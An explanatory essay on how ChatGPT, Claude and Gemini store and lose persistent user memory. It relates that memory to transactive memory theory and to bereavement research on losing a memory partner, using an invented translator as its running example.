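# What users lose when AI assistants forget, and how memory continuity should be governed

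## What AI assistants remember and the ways they forget

AI assistants are chat programs built on large language models. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, now have persistent memory, meaning they keep information about a user and use it in later conversations. A person can mention a nut allergy in March and get suitable recipes in June. This saves users from repeating themselves, and some will stop keeping their own record of what the assistant holds. But the memory can disappear. A user may delete it by mistake, the provider may change how its software condenses old chats, an account may close, or the user may move to a competitor and leave the record behind. The loss depends on what the assistant held, where the software kept it and which part is gone.

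### How a program without memory acquires one

A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and conversations do not change them. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude without its memory feature as a "stateless chat interface". Even within a single conversation, the model can use earlier turns only because the app sends them again with each new message.

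A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. It must hold the provider's instructions, uploaded documents, the conversation so far and anything from memory. Context windows have grown a great deal, but *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory designs, still calls it impractical to put a user's whole history into every prompt. Anthropic's developer page *Memory tool* likewise warns that in long-running work, loading everything at once would overwhelm the window. A product with memory therefore has to pick a small part of months or years of text and give it to the model at the right moment.

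AI assistants remember information about users in three ways, often combined. The simplest is the saved memory, a single stored statement about the user ("is vegetarian"), which the user can usually see and edit. OpenAI added saved memories to ChatGPT in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, the company's account of its current system.

Another way is to keep transcripts of past conversations and search them on demand. The software finds passages that resemble the user's request and copies them into the context window before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. When the programmer Simon Willison examined an early version in Claude, he found two tools, one for searching past conversations and one for fetching recent ones. The user could see each time Claude used a tool, and the model worked from the old text itself rather than from a summary or profile.

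The third way is the inferred profile, a summary of the user that the system writes from many conversations, typically in the background. The summary goes beyond what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memories, cites an entry that records a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions.

### A constructed example: the translator

The following case is invented. A self-employed translator works from German into English and has used one assistant for two years. By now it holds:

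1. **Client preferences.** A Hamburg law firm wants "must" and never "shall" in its contracts. A museum in Zurich wants British spelling.
2. **A glossary.** It runs to some 600 pairs of terms, which she built up job by job.
3. **The reasons for past decisions.** She renders *Geschäftsführer* as "managing director" for most clients and as "chief executive" for one, whose American parent company had complained.
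4. **Family circumstances.** Her father has had a stroke, and she accepts no deadlines on Tuesdays or Thursdays.
5. **An inferred profile of her working style.** She drafts fast, revises late, and wants doubtful passages listed before anything else. She never told the assistant this.
6. **Shared shorthand.** "The Basel treatment" stands for a set of edits that emerged over a dozen chats about one client's reports: shorter sentences, fewer abstract nouns, footnotes folded into the text.

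A saved memory can hold a client's preference but not a glossary of 600 pairs. Unless she keeps the glossary in a file, its only complete version is scattered across the transcripts. The reasons are scattered there too, and they are harder to search for because she may not remember that a reason exists until someone asks for it. The profile has no original that she wrote and could consult.

### From a remark to its reappearance

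Suppose that in March, while asking for help with a lease, she mentions in passing that the Hamburg firm can't stand the word "shall". Several things have to go right for that remark to help her in May.

The app first stores the exchange as a transcript. Software then decides whether the remark deserves a lasting entry, a step that Nguyen and colleagues call admission. A system that admits too much records passing remarks as facts about the user, while one that admits too little discards evidence that later conversations need. Users rarely make this decision themselves. Of the 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory examined in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, and the system extracted the rest on its own.

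A new entry also has to fit with the old ones. It may supersede an earlier fact, correct a mistake, or only appear to contradict an earlier entry when each holds in its own context. Nguyen and colleagues warn against always replacing the older statement with the newest one. If the translator said in January that a London client insists on "shall", a later statement about a different context would then erase a preference that still stands.

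In May she pastes in another lease and asks for a draft. The software compares this request with what it has stored and copies the closest matches into the context window. If she doesn't name the firm, the software may not retrieve the preference. Even if the preference is in the context window, the model may still write "shall".

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, put these last two steps into a formula. In simplified notation, the value *V* of a stored memory for a given request is a product:

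$$V = p \times g$$

Here *p* is the probability that the software retrieves the memory for that request, and *g* is the gain in the quality of the result once the memory is in the window. When *p* is zero, *V* is zero however good the memory is, so even a flawless glossary would contribute nothing to the translator's work on the lease.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the end of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to a new version of a memory system it calls dreaming. A background process goes through many conversations and synthesises from them a "memory state", which it keeps revising. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. An earlier version of dreaming had supplemented saved memories since April 2025, but OpenAI says it was never good enough to work alone. Saved memories, the older design, went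 stale, so ChatGPT might keep suggesting takeaways in Singapore to someone who had long been home.

Users see this memory through a summary page, where they can add or correct information. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources under a personalised answer may not show every factor. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT also draws on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, which is useful for a glossary or a firm client rule. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* tells users to put anything they want ChatGPT always to keep in mind on that list, because ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats.

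Anthropic moved in nearly the opposite direction. Claude's older memory was a single synthesis of the user's chats, updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced its replacement, a set of short files, one per topic, that Claude writes during the chat. The user can open, edit or delete each file. Paid plans add a search over past transcripts. By default Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, so it would probably not remember the translator's father's stroke until she changed a setting, and the change would not apply to what she had already said.

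Gemini's Memory feature uses the chats in the user's activity log to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights". The feature was on by default when it reached the United Kingdom, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Users can also add explicit instructions and edit or delete them one at a time in the settings, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes. These instructions stay until the user deletes them, but chats in the activity log expire after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If the translator had spent her two years with Gemini on the default setting, the transcripts of the first six months would already be gone, and perhaps the story of the American parent company with them.

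The most awkward difference between the products is what happens to memory when a user deletes a chat. Deleting a chat in Gemini stops it from using the contents for personalisation, although Google tells people who have connected other apps to disconnect the relevant one too, since Gemini might find the same fact there. Claude keeps memory entries after the conversation that produced them is deleted. A saved memory in ChatGPT can also outlast its chat, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both. A translator who deletes old chats to tidy her sidebar might therefore lose both a preference and the conversation behind it in one product, but in another keep the preference and lose the only record of why she adopted it.

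### Six kinds of forgetting

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish forgetting from deleting. Forgetting makes a memory less prominent, less detailed or less likely to come up, while some representation of it stays in storage. Deleting changes what the system stores, treats as active or can recover. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" is a form of forgetting, because the chat or file the information came from is not removed.

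People say an assistant has forgotten something whenever it can no longer do what it did before. This broad everyday usage covers at least six different events.

| Kind of forgetting | What is gone | What is left | Can the user recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | The information's effect on this answer | The stored item, intact | Usually, by asking more precisely or searching |
| Loss of detail in summarising | Particulars, exceptions, reasons | The summary, and perhaps the transcript | Only from the transcript or the user's own notes |
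| Silent rewriting of a profile | The earlier version of the profile | A newer version | Only from a version history, an old export or the transcripts |
| Deletion | The stored item | Possibly copies, or statements derived from it | Rarely from the provider; sometimes from those copies |
| Closure of an account or service | Access to everything at once, then often the data | Whatever the user exported earlier | Only from that export, unless the account reopens |
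| Model retirement | The model that used the memory | Often the whole stored memory | The memory, yes; the old model's way of using it, only if the provider brings the model back |

**Failed retrieval** is common on benchmarks. Behnam and Wang tested memory systems on LongMemEval, which asks questions about conversation histories of roughly 490 turns, and on LoCoMo, which asks many questions about one long series of dialogues. The retrieval software missed 54% of the memories needed to answer the questions on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo, although all of them were in the store. In Mem0, a memory system already in commercial use, the missed memories had a median rank of 139 out of 291, and only the top few fit into the space available. The tests used particular retrievers with fixed limits, and a product that combines search with a profile may do better.

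According to OpenAI test figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. On questions whose right answer changes over time, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large gains for one year, but the memory still fails on about one factual question in six and more than one preference in four. Because the tests score the answer the user receives, they can't show where the failure occurred. A user who has asked the assistant to avoid "shall" and gets a draft full of it can't tell either whether the software never stored her request, failed to find it or ignored it. She has to supply the information again from memory only if it was never stored.

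Any compact design involves some **loss of detail in summarising**. A system that keeps original exchanges preserves context but needs more storage. Keeping only extracted facts or summaries saves space but, according to Nguyen and colleagues, may drop context or carry an extraction error into the profile. "Prefers plain legal English" would be a fair summary of the translator's Hamburg contracts, but it would omit the word "must", the name of the firm, and the London client who wants the reverse. Her client preferences can survive as single sentences. Her reasons are most at risk, because a summary tends to keep the decision and drop the argument for it.

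Keeping a profile current risks **silent rewriting**. The process that changes a planned trip into a past one can also replace a description that was still right, without requiring anyone's approval. OpenAI says that what ChatGPT derives from chat history can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember. Some ChatGPT plans offer a version history for saved memories.

A provider can also rewrite everyone's memory at once by changing the design. When Anthropic moved users from the daily synthesis to topic files, anyone who thought that Claude had "forgotten something in that migration" could export the old memory and paste the missing part back in until September 9, 2026. This offer appeared in an earlier copy of the same help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It was a better remedy than many software changes come with, but it worked only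 for people who noticed a gap before the date passed, and a gap in an inferred profile is hard to notice. The translator would miss her glossary the same day, but she might take months to realise that the assistant no longer put the doubtful passages first.

**Deletion** can be deliberate or automatic. Claude's settings let users pause memory, which keeps existing memories without using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them all. Software can also delete memories automatically to keep a store small. Behnam and Wang show that this is risky because a system that judges memories by their past usefulness can't tell a worthless memory from a good one that was never retrieved. In their tests, discarding memories by estimated usefulness did no better than chance. Better estimates helped to tell needed memories from unneeded ones, but usefulness on past questions still didn't predict usefulness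 on new ones. The translator's reason for using "chief executive" might go unused for two years and then matter once, when the client changes owners.

AI assistants can also lose memories through technical faults. IsDown's *Issues with ChatGPT Memory* (2025), an outage monitor's record, dates the start of OpenAI's investigation into missing ChatGPT memories to November 6, 2025. OpenAI then reported in its incident log that it had partly recovered memories for some affected users, though those who had created new memories during the incident might have gaps. In another update, the company said it was still working to recover memories from before the incident. The log is good evidence that stored memories can disappear without any action by the user, and that a provider may be able to restore some of them.

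Other incidents looked similar to users but involved different failures. On December 1, 2026, ChatGPT histories went blank. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Chats Went Missing in an Outage*, reported that OpenAI applied a fix within 14 minutes and had announced no lost chats, which suggests the records were temporarily unavailable, not deleted. In an incident on August 4, 2026, the problem was with saving conversations in the first place. Pingoru's *Elevated ChatGPT conversation errors affecting Plus, Pro, Business, and Edu users* (2026) reproduces a warning that some conversation turns "may not be saved". Text that the app never stored can't be restored from a backup. Users see the same empty screen in each case, so someone who starts rebuilding a glossary from old invoices may be doing unnecessary work.

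**Closure** removes all six of the translator's holdings at once, and someone other than her or the provider may make that decision. On business plans, for example, an organisation's owner can switch Claude's memory off for every member. According to Anthropic's page at the time of the migration, this permanently deleted everyone's entries. Under the later rules, Anthropic keeps the entries and Claude can use them again if the owner switches memory back on, but until then members cannot view or delete them in their settings. A member who had read the old page would therefore have wrongly concluded that the entries were gone. The main protection against closure is an export made beforehand, where the product offers one.

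**Model retirement**, a provider's withdrawal of a model, may leave stored memory untouched. Persistent memory is kept outside the model's parameters, so a successor can receive the same saved memories, search the same transcripts and work from the same profile. Some users still report the change as a loss. The translator would keep her client preferences and glossary almost intact, since any competent model can follow "must, never shall". She might lose part of "the Basel treatment". A stored note might list the three edits, and the new model would carry them out. But she and the old model had settled by trial and correction how far to shorten a sentence and which footnotes to keep, and much of that may never have been recorded in the note.

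## Transactive memory, and whether a person and an assistant can share one

In many households one partner knows when the car needs servicing and the other knows which vaccinations the children have had. Neither learns the other's subject, because asking is easier. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel described this arrangement as transactive memory in a 1985 book chapter, *Cognitive Interdependence in Close Relationships*. The translator and her assistant seem to have a similar arrangement. She no longer keeps her own list of clients' preferences, because the assistant has one. If the theory applies to them, she could lose more than the list when the assistant forgets, because she has organized her own memory around the assistant's.

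### How two people share a memory

The 1985 chapter defined transactive memory as the combination of the knowledge that individuals hold and the communication between them. By that definition, two experts who never speak don't share a transactive memory, and neither do two people who talk all day but know exactly the same things.

Partners can use each other's knowledge because each has a directory, a rough record of what the other knows. Wegner took the idea from computing, where separate machines can share their memories if each keeps a short, current list of what the others contain. A person's directory likewise holds labels rather than details, such as "ask him about vaccinations". *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) describes how people fill in their directories. People begin with stereotypes about someone's age or sex. Later they agree on who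 will handle what, notice who is better at a subject, or remember who encountered a piece of information first, most recently or for the longest time.

Once the partners have directories, they can share each stage of remembering. In encoding, new information goes to whoever is responsible for it, so he gets the letter from the clinic. In storage, he remembers the dates and she remembers only that he has them. In retrieval, she asks him for the dates.

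Partners can also retrieve a memory together. In the chapter's example, a guest asks Rudy where he and his wife Lulu got the stuffed goose on their mantelpiece. Rudy remembers that they were in British Columbia but not the name of the place, so he asks Lulu. She thinks it was near Kelowna or Penticton, somewhere along the lake. When he mentions that the area had lots of fruit stands, she remembers that it was Peachland. The trip is shared knowledge because both of them remember it. The towns she named and the fruit stands he mentioned are differentiated knowledge, which only one partner holds in detail. The answer is integrated knowledge because they reached it by combining what each remembered, and possibly neither could have reached it alone.

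Researchers often shorten all this to "a shared understanding of who knows what". In their review of the field, *Transactive Memory Systems*, Lewis and Herndon (2011) object that this leaves out too much. A group can know who knows what and still have little differentiated knowledge, or no effective way to retrieve it. The short version also leaves out how the system changes with use. After the goose, Rudy has one more reason to leave place names to Lulu, so over the years she will come to know more of them while he knows fewer.

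### The 1991 experiment with couples

Wegner, Erber and Raymond reasoned that if couples have such a system, imposing a different one from outside should interfere with it. They recruited 59 couples who had been dating exclusively for at least three months and randomly assigned them to work either with their partners or with opposite-sex strangers from other couples. They also told some pairs of each kind, chosen at random, which topics each person should remember. One person might take food and history, for example, and the other the remaining topics. The other pairs got no such instruction.

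Each pair studied 64 sentences on seven topics, including science, spelling, alcohol and television, at four sentences every 30 seconds. They expected a joint test but could not talk while studying. The partners then spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle before the researchers separated them and asked each to write down every underlined word or phrase they could remember. An item counted for the pair if either partner recalled it.

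| Average items recalled per pair | No division of topics | Imposed division of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Couples did better than strangers when left to themselves but worse when a division was imposed, which lowered the couples' scores by almost a quarter. The strangers' apparent gain was not statistically significant. One sentence in the paper gives different averages for strangers, 25.43 and 30.78, but also reports that difference as non-significant. The experiment shows that the division hurt couples, but not that it helped strangers. The researchers suspected that any imposed plan takes practice before it helps.

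The couples already had their own way of dividing the topics. Asked separately which of them knew more about each one, partners agreed on 5.52 of the seven, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. Wegner and colleagues had expected couples to follow the assigned plan some of the time and their own the rest, so that neither partner would remember some items. Instead, couples did clearly worse than strangers only on topics they already considered their own and were then assigned, recalling 17% of the items against the strangers' 28%. The researchers compare this to a tennis stroke that falters when the player starts to analyse it. But this explanation rests on 21 pairs and a pattern nobody had predicted, and the statistical test for the pattern as a whole fell short of significance. The evidence for the interference itself is much stronger. Puzzle scores did not differ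 between the groups, so the instruction probably didn't just annoy or distract the couples.

The experiment is limited as a guide to assistants because the partners never spoke during the study period or the test. Its results concern how couples divide up learning, not the kind of conversation that led to Peachland. The couples' advantage without instructions was also modest, and the researchers call it not particularly robust. An outsider's ability to disrupt the couples' system is more convincing evidence that they had one.

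### From couples to teams, and to people with tools

*Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, by Barnier, Klein and Harris, traces how the theory spread from couples to the study of organisations. Researchers who study organisations can seldom give a working team a list of sentences to memorise, so they usually look for three outward signs of a transactive memory: members know different things (specialisation), rely on one another's knowledge (credibility), and combine it smoothly (coordination).

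Lewis and Herndon warn that these are signs of a transactive memory, not parts of it, and that no single sign is enough to show that one exists. A team may coordinate well because it has a strict schedule or boss. The same caution applies to an AI assistant, which may coordinate well with its user because it does what it is told.

Distributed cognition is the broader view that people and tools together can remember and reason. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave a well-known example in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). Before landing, an airline crew works out the speeds at which to change the wing settings, and the pilots slide small markers to those points on the rim of the airspeed dial. They can then compare the needle with the markers instead of holding the numbers in their heads. Hutchins treated the whole cockpit, including both crew and instruments, as the thing that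 remembers.

A plastic marker can belong to a system of that sort without knowing anything about the pilot. Transactive memory asks for more. Each party must have a memory of its own and a directory of the other's, and they must communicate. The translator and her assistant clearly form a system of distributed cognition, but so would the translator and a sheet of client rules taped to her monitor. (Whether such an object can be part of her mind, as the extended mind thesis holds, is a separate question.)

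### Does an assistant meet the conditions?

The 1985 theory already covered notebooks. People's knowledge of their own memory includes labels and locations for things they have written down, so a person's directory can include a shelf as well as a spouse. Unlike a spouse, though, a shelf has no directory of what the person knows. Other helpers fall between the two.

| Memory partner | Does the user know what it holds? | Does it hold a record of what the user knows? | Do both sides update? |
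|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Yes, because she wrote it, though she may forget old pages | No | No, only she does |
| Search engine | In outline: public information, little of it about her | At most a guess from past searches | Its index changes, but not through any agreement with her |
| Secretary | Mostly, and she can ask | Yes, after some time together | Yes, often by explicit agreement |
| Spouse | In outline, with mistakes | In outline, with mistakes | Yes, mostly without discussing it |
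| Assistant with persistent memory | In part: what she told it to keep, less of what it inferred | In part: her skills and background, not what she is keeping in her head | Both change, but often separately |

**What the user knows about the assistant's memory.** The translator's directory only needs labels for what the assistant has stored. She knows that it has her glossary and her clients' rules. But she doesn't know about its inferred profile of how she works because, like much of what an assistant stores, the profile was saved without her asking. A settings page can tell her about it if the page is complete and she reads it.

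Her directory can also become outdated. If a background update drops the reason for using "chief executive", she will still believe the assistant has it. Spouses forget things too, and couples' directories contain errors, so this alone doesn't rule out sharing a transactive memory with an assistant. But a spouse who has forgotten will often say so, whereas a language model may produce a plausible reason that she can't check against her own memory.

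**What the assistant's memory contains about the user's knowledge.** A saved memory might read "experienced legal translator, skip the basic terminology". This is a real directory entry, and it changes how the assistant explains things, but it does not record what the translator is remembering for both of them. Lulu did not have to remember the fruit stands because Rudy did. An assistant's software does not ordinarily omit a remark from storage on the grounds that the user will remember it. The division of labour therefore runs in one direction, with the user letting herself forget things because the assistant has stored them.

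**Whether the updating is mutual.** When one partner says "I'll do the bills from now on", both partners update their directories, and the speaker takes on the duty of opening the envelopes and noticing when a rate goes up. The translator can tell her assistant to keep track of client rules, and it may save the instruction. But if a client phones with a new rule, the assistant won't have it until she types it in, whereas a secretary might have taken the call. And when the software revises its profile of her overnight, her own directory doesn't change unless she happens to look.

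The assistant comes closest to a human partner in retrieval. Suppose the translator asks why she once departed from "managing director". The assistant searches the old transcripts and finds three possible clients. She says it was the one with the American parent company, and the assistant searches again and finds the complaint. Each supplied a clue the other needed, much as Rudy and Lulu did. She couldn't do this with a notebook, which can't respond to a partial memory, or with a search engine, which can respond but has no record of her clients.

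### What studies of generative AI have measured

Research that applies the theory to generative AI has grown quickly in 2026, but most of it concerns AI as a source of general knowledge. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 knowledge workers, 11 of whom used generative AI daily or almost daily. The participants knew fairly well what the AI was good at. The AI could pick up a user's background during a chat, but "as soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again", one said. Participants also checked its output in a way they would not check a trusted colleague's, and several described the relationship in terms of rank, such as boss and employee. Meske and colleagues conclude that the AI has only a temporary memory bound to the conversation, and no lasting directory of its human partner.

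Persistent memory overturns part of that conclusion, because a note about a user's expertise can now carry over from one chat to the next, which is what these participants found missing. It does less about their other complaint, that the AI waited for instructions and never asked them about things they were likely to know.

Mahir Akgun and Sacip Toker's *Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership* (2026) introduced a questionnaire called the Transactive Memory System with Generative AI (TMS-GenAI) scale, using samples of 437 people in Türkiye and 476 in the United States. It covers the three usual signs of transactive memory, people's opinion of their own thinking and memory, and their habit of offloading work to AI. The questions about respondents' own abilities and about offloading grouped in much the same way in both countries, but those about teamwork did not. The paper presents the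 scale as a first stage of development that needs further testing.

For *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) then gave students a version of it and analysed 891 responses, 645 from the United States and 246 from Türkiye. Students practised with AI were more likely to report critical thinking only to the extent that they also deliberately divided the work with the tool or substantially reworked its output. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show causation, and it measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question, backed by a follow-up about tactics.

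The wording of the items has little to do with persistent memory. "Ability to remember" refers to the student's own memory ("I am proud of my memory"), and other items cover whether the student knows which topics to rely on the AI for. None covers what the AI has stored about the student, or whether the student could say what that is. A student could score high on every item while using an assistant that forgets everything when the window closes.

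Lewis and Herndon's warning also applies to the survey. Specialisation and coordination merged into one factor in these data, and the main model omits credibility because it had almost no correlation with critical thinking. This is a reasonable way to model critical thinking, but it is not evidence that the students and the AI had a transactive memory, which would require specialisation, coordination and credibility to appear together.

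The only experiment in the group had a similar result. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) followed 42 undergraduates on a data visualisation course who used a small language model on their own computers. The researchers randomly assigned them to think first and then consult the model, to consult it and then check its output, or to use it as they liked. By the end, credibility scores, adjusted for starting scores, were lowest among those who had to think first (5.65) and highest among those with no restrictions (6.60). Scores for specialisation and coordination did not differ significantly, though with so few students the study could have missed a real difference. The instructions appear to have changed how far students trusted the tool, but not how they divided knowledge with it.

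*Hivemind* (2026) proposes a system in which colleagues' assistants keep a lasting memory of decisions and past failures from their users' work and pass it on when someone else needs it. In its example, a worker called Alice has trouble with a login system and asks her assistant for relevant context, which no central database holds. This would help human teams, whose members often don't know who has the expertise they need. But Alice would no longer need to know who has it either, because the software would keep track for her. She would then depend on the software to locate knowledge as well as to provide it.

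None of the four studies of users tested what people know about an assistant's persistent memory, or whether they remember less because of it. The 1991 experiment suggests that researchers could impose a new split between what the user remembers and what the assistant remembers, then see whether this harms recall more for long-standing users than for new ones. If it did, that would be better evidence of a shared memory system than users' answers to questions about trust.

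### Whether to call it transactive memory

The case for using the term rests mainly on what the user does. The translator has given up part of her own record, keeps a directory entry in its place, and gets the details back by asking. The knowledge is differentiated, since she could not recite 600 pairs of terms. Hopf and colleagues (2024), whose work Akgun and Toker summarise, argue that people take an intelligent system into their transactive memory once it has shown enough mastery of a task, especially a complex one. On this view, the partner's inner workings matter little as long as people can rely on it. Human partnerships are not perfectly mutual either. A busy executive may have only a vague idea of what her secretary knows, yet few people would deny that they share the remembering.

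However, the theory was about two memories that adjust to each other, and an assistant does only some of the adjusting. It takes on no lasting responsibility for a subject, and it doesn't rely on the user to remember anything. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, considers it an open question whether teams of humans and AI can develop a transactive memory at all. The user may also have to do the work of keeping the partnership going. Çögenli (2026), in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, studied the record of a founder without technical training who developed a mobile app with an AI assistant over 843 conversational turns. Çögenli analysed the record twice, once with Claude and once with ChatGPT, starting from the question of how the user kept the work continuous despite the system's limited memory. The analysis with Claude came to focus on "continuity labour", the effort needed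 to keep the collaboration usable. This is one project, and AI systems helped to interpret it. But if a user has to supply the history again at every session, the assistant holds nothing about the project that the user lacks, so there is no differentiated knowledge and the comparison with a couple fails.

Persistent memory weakens that last objection, because the assistant can now hold the history, but it does not supply the mutual directory. By the full definition, most people and their assistants therefore do not share a transactive memory. The user has only their own half of one, which consists of a directory of knowledge kept elsewhere and a habit of not learning what they believe is safely stored there.

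The person's half of a transactive memory may be enough to explain the loss. Wegner and colleagues suggested that when a relationship ends, each person suddenly becomes responsible for everything the other used to handle. This could happen to the translator whether or not her assistant ever had a directory of what she knew. Predictions that depend on a partner who adjusted to her or relied on her are harder to apply to an assistant. Bereaved people have lost such a partner, so their experience can help separate the loss of a mutual relationship from the loss of what the partner handled.

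## What bereavement research shows about losing a memory partner

The 1985 chapter by Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel has a passage headed "Parting With Transactive Memory", about what happens to a person's memory when a close relationship ends. It makes six predictions. Suppose that Lulu, who remembered where the stuffed goose came from, has died and left Rudy on his own:

1. He finds it harder to make up his mind, because he used to work out what events meant by discussing them with her.
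2. He loses access to whatever only she knew. He notices this slowly, one item at a time, as he needs things he would once have asked her for.
3. He loses skills, because some of what he could do depended on her part in it.
4. Whole areas of his experience slip away without his noticing, since nobody brings them up any more.
5. He has more trouble recalling even his own memories, because she was part of the setting in which he formed them.
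6. He doesn't start storing the kinds of information that she used to store.

The chapter derived these predictions from the theory and did not test them on bereaved people. They are hard to test because a death changes so much else in the survivor's life. Most later research has measured grief or general memory ability rather than access to what the dead person knew.

### What couples remember together and apart

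If losing a partner makes remembering harder, couples should remember more together than apart. Barnier, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* (2018) with 39 Australian couples who had been married for an average of 49 years. They first tested husbands and wives in separate rooms at home, then tested them together a week later. The couples learned a list of 24 words, named the countries of Europe, and gave the full names of shared friends and acquaintances.

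The researchers compared each couple's joint score with the total number of different items the partners recalled separately, because two people nearly always remember more than one person does. Pairs of strangers usually fall short of that total, probably because each person's way of searching memory disrupts the other's.

| Average items recalled per couple | Apart, lists combined | Together |
|---|---|---|
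| Word list, first attempt | 13.81 | 11.92 |
| Word list, fourth attempt | 20.51 | 20.43 |
| European countries | 26.56 | 29.79 |
| Mutual friends | 30.85 | 47.64 |

Working together didn't help the couples remember the word list, which was new to both partners, but it helped a great deal when they tried to remember their own friends. The researchers retested 32 of the couples two years later and found the same pattern. Most of the couples who had gained more from working together the first time did so again.

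Couples may have named more friends together partly because, when working separately, both partners spent time on the same obvious names. This overlap can't explain the whole gain. Each person alone named about 19 friends, so even two lists with no names in common would have held only 38, ten fewer than the couples produced together. Practice is harder to rule out, because the joint session always came second.

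Couples who organised their search, with suggestions like "Let's start with our church friends", also gained more on the friends task. How close they felt to each other made no measurable difference. A widowed person may therefore lose a way of searching memory as well as the facts their partner remembered.

*Reaping what they sow* gives some support to the prediction about one's own memories. Twenty long-married older couples recalled more details of past events together than alone. Twenty young couples recalled no more together than alone, but they gave plenty of detail in both cases. The experiments separated these couples only for the length of a test, though. They measured how much a partner helps, and a widowed person might get some of that help from photographs or their children.

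### Memory partners and grief in the Aarhus study

Harris, Brookman and O'Connor (2021), in *It's not who you lose, it's who you are*, asked bereaved people how they had shared remembering with the person who died. They used the Aarhus Bereavement Study, which followed people in and around Aarhus, Denmark, who had lost a husband or wife in 2017 or early 2018, and adult children who had lost a parent. Eighteen months after the death, 616 partners and 276 adult children rated 15 statements about how they had shared remembering, such as whether tasks had needed both people's specialised knowledge. Participants also reported everyday memory failures and chose, from seven pairs of overlapping circles, the pair that best showed how far their identity was merged with the dead person's.

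Among partners, transactive memory scores were almost unrelated to grief at 18 months (a correlation of r = .027, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Grief was stronger in those who still saw their identity as merged with the dead person's (r = .401) and in those with more everyday memory failures (r = .353). Among adult children, transactive memory scores correlated modestly with grief (r = .252). Once the researchers accounted for the other measures, transactive memory scores did not predict grief in either group, but memory failures and merged identity after the death still did.

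Harris and colleagues think the memory failures are more likely to come from dwelling on the loss, which leaves people paying less attention to their surroundings, than from losing a memory partner. In support of this, adult children reported more failures than bereaved partners did, even though the partners had slightly higher transactive memory scores. The children were also some 25 years younger, however, so age may have affected the comparison. The paper does not report whether people with higher transactive memory scores had more memory failures, which would have been a more direct test.

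All the measures were self-reports, and people rated their former arrangement a year and a half after it had ended, when grief may have affected how they remembered it. The transactive memory scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points around the partners' average of 53, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

A more basic limit is that the main outcome was grief, and none of the six predictions was that losing a memory partner prolongs grief. A widower could cope well and still not know where his wife kept the insurance papers, and a questionnaire about forgetting to pass on messages would not reveal this. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence against the 1985 predictions, but it is a good reason not to use distress to measure how much information people have lost.

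### Memory tests before and after the death of a spouse

Large surveys of ageing repeat memory tests every few years, so researchers can compare people's scores before and after they are widowed. Cabaraban, Bordone and Weber (2025) did this in *Resource or crisis?* with about 73,000 Europeans aged 50 and over. Interviewers read out ten words and asked people to recall them immediately and again after a delay, for a maximum score of 20. Before any adjustment, retired women recalled 0.55 fewer words after being widowed, and retired men recalled 0.44 fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age, survey wave and difficulty with daily activities.

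Only women in the category "homemaker" showed a fall in word recall that remained after those adjustments. Some of them may have left the household's finances to their husbands, which would fit the theory, but the survey data don't show which spouse had remembered what. The category is also loose, since about 40% of the people in it were unemployed, sick or disabled rather than homemakers.

*Life after loss* (2025) reports a different pattern in US surveys from 1998 to 2018. Women widowed in midlife had lower cognitive scores in the first two years of widowhood than when they were married, but women widowed in old age had higher ones. Men's scores did not change. Older studies also had mixed results. INS (2024), a neuropsychology conference programme, contrasts a 2005 study by Aartsen and colleagues, which found faster memory decline after the loss of a spouse, with a 2017 study by Wörn and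 colleagues, which found only a temporary drop in older women's reasoning. The evidence does not consistently show that widowhood damages memory in general.

Even where scores fall, losing a memory partner is only one possible cause. Widowed people are also under stress, and many are depressed, isolated or short of money. A few comparisons help tell these causes apart.

Divorce also ends a memory partnership, but *Life after loss* found no link between divorce and cognitive change in either sex. The loss may be less complete because a divorced person can still call an ex-spouse with a question. The severity of grief seems to matter more. The scientific society SBSM describes a large seven-year study in which cognition declined faster in people with complicated grief, a severe and lasting form, than in people who had not been bereaved. Widowed people who were not seriously impaired by the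 loss had also lost a memory partner, but they showed no decline.

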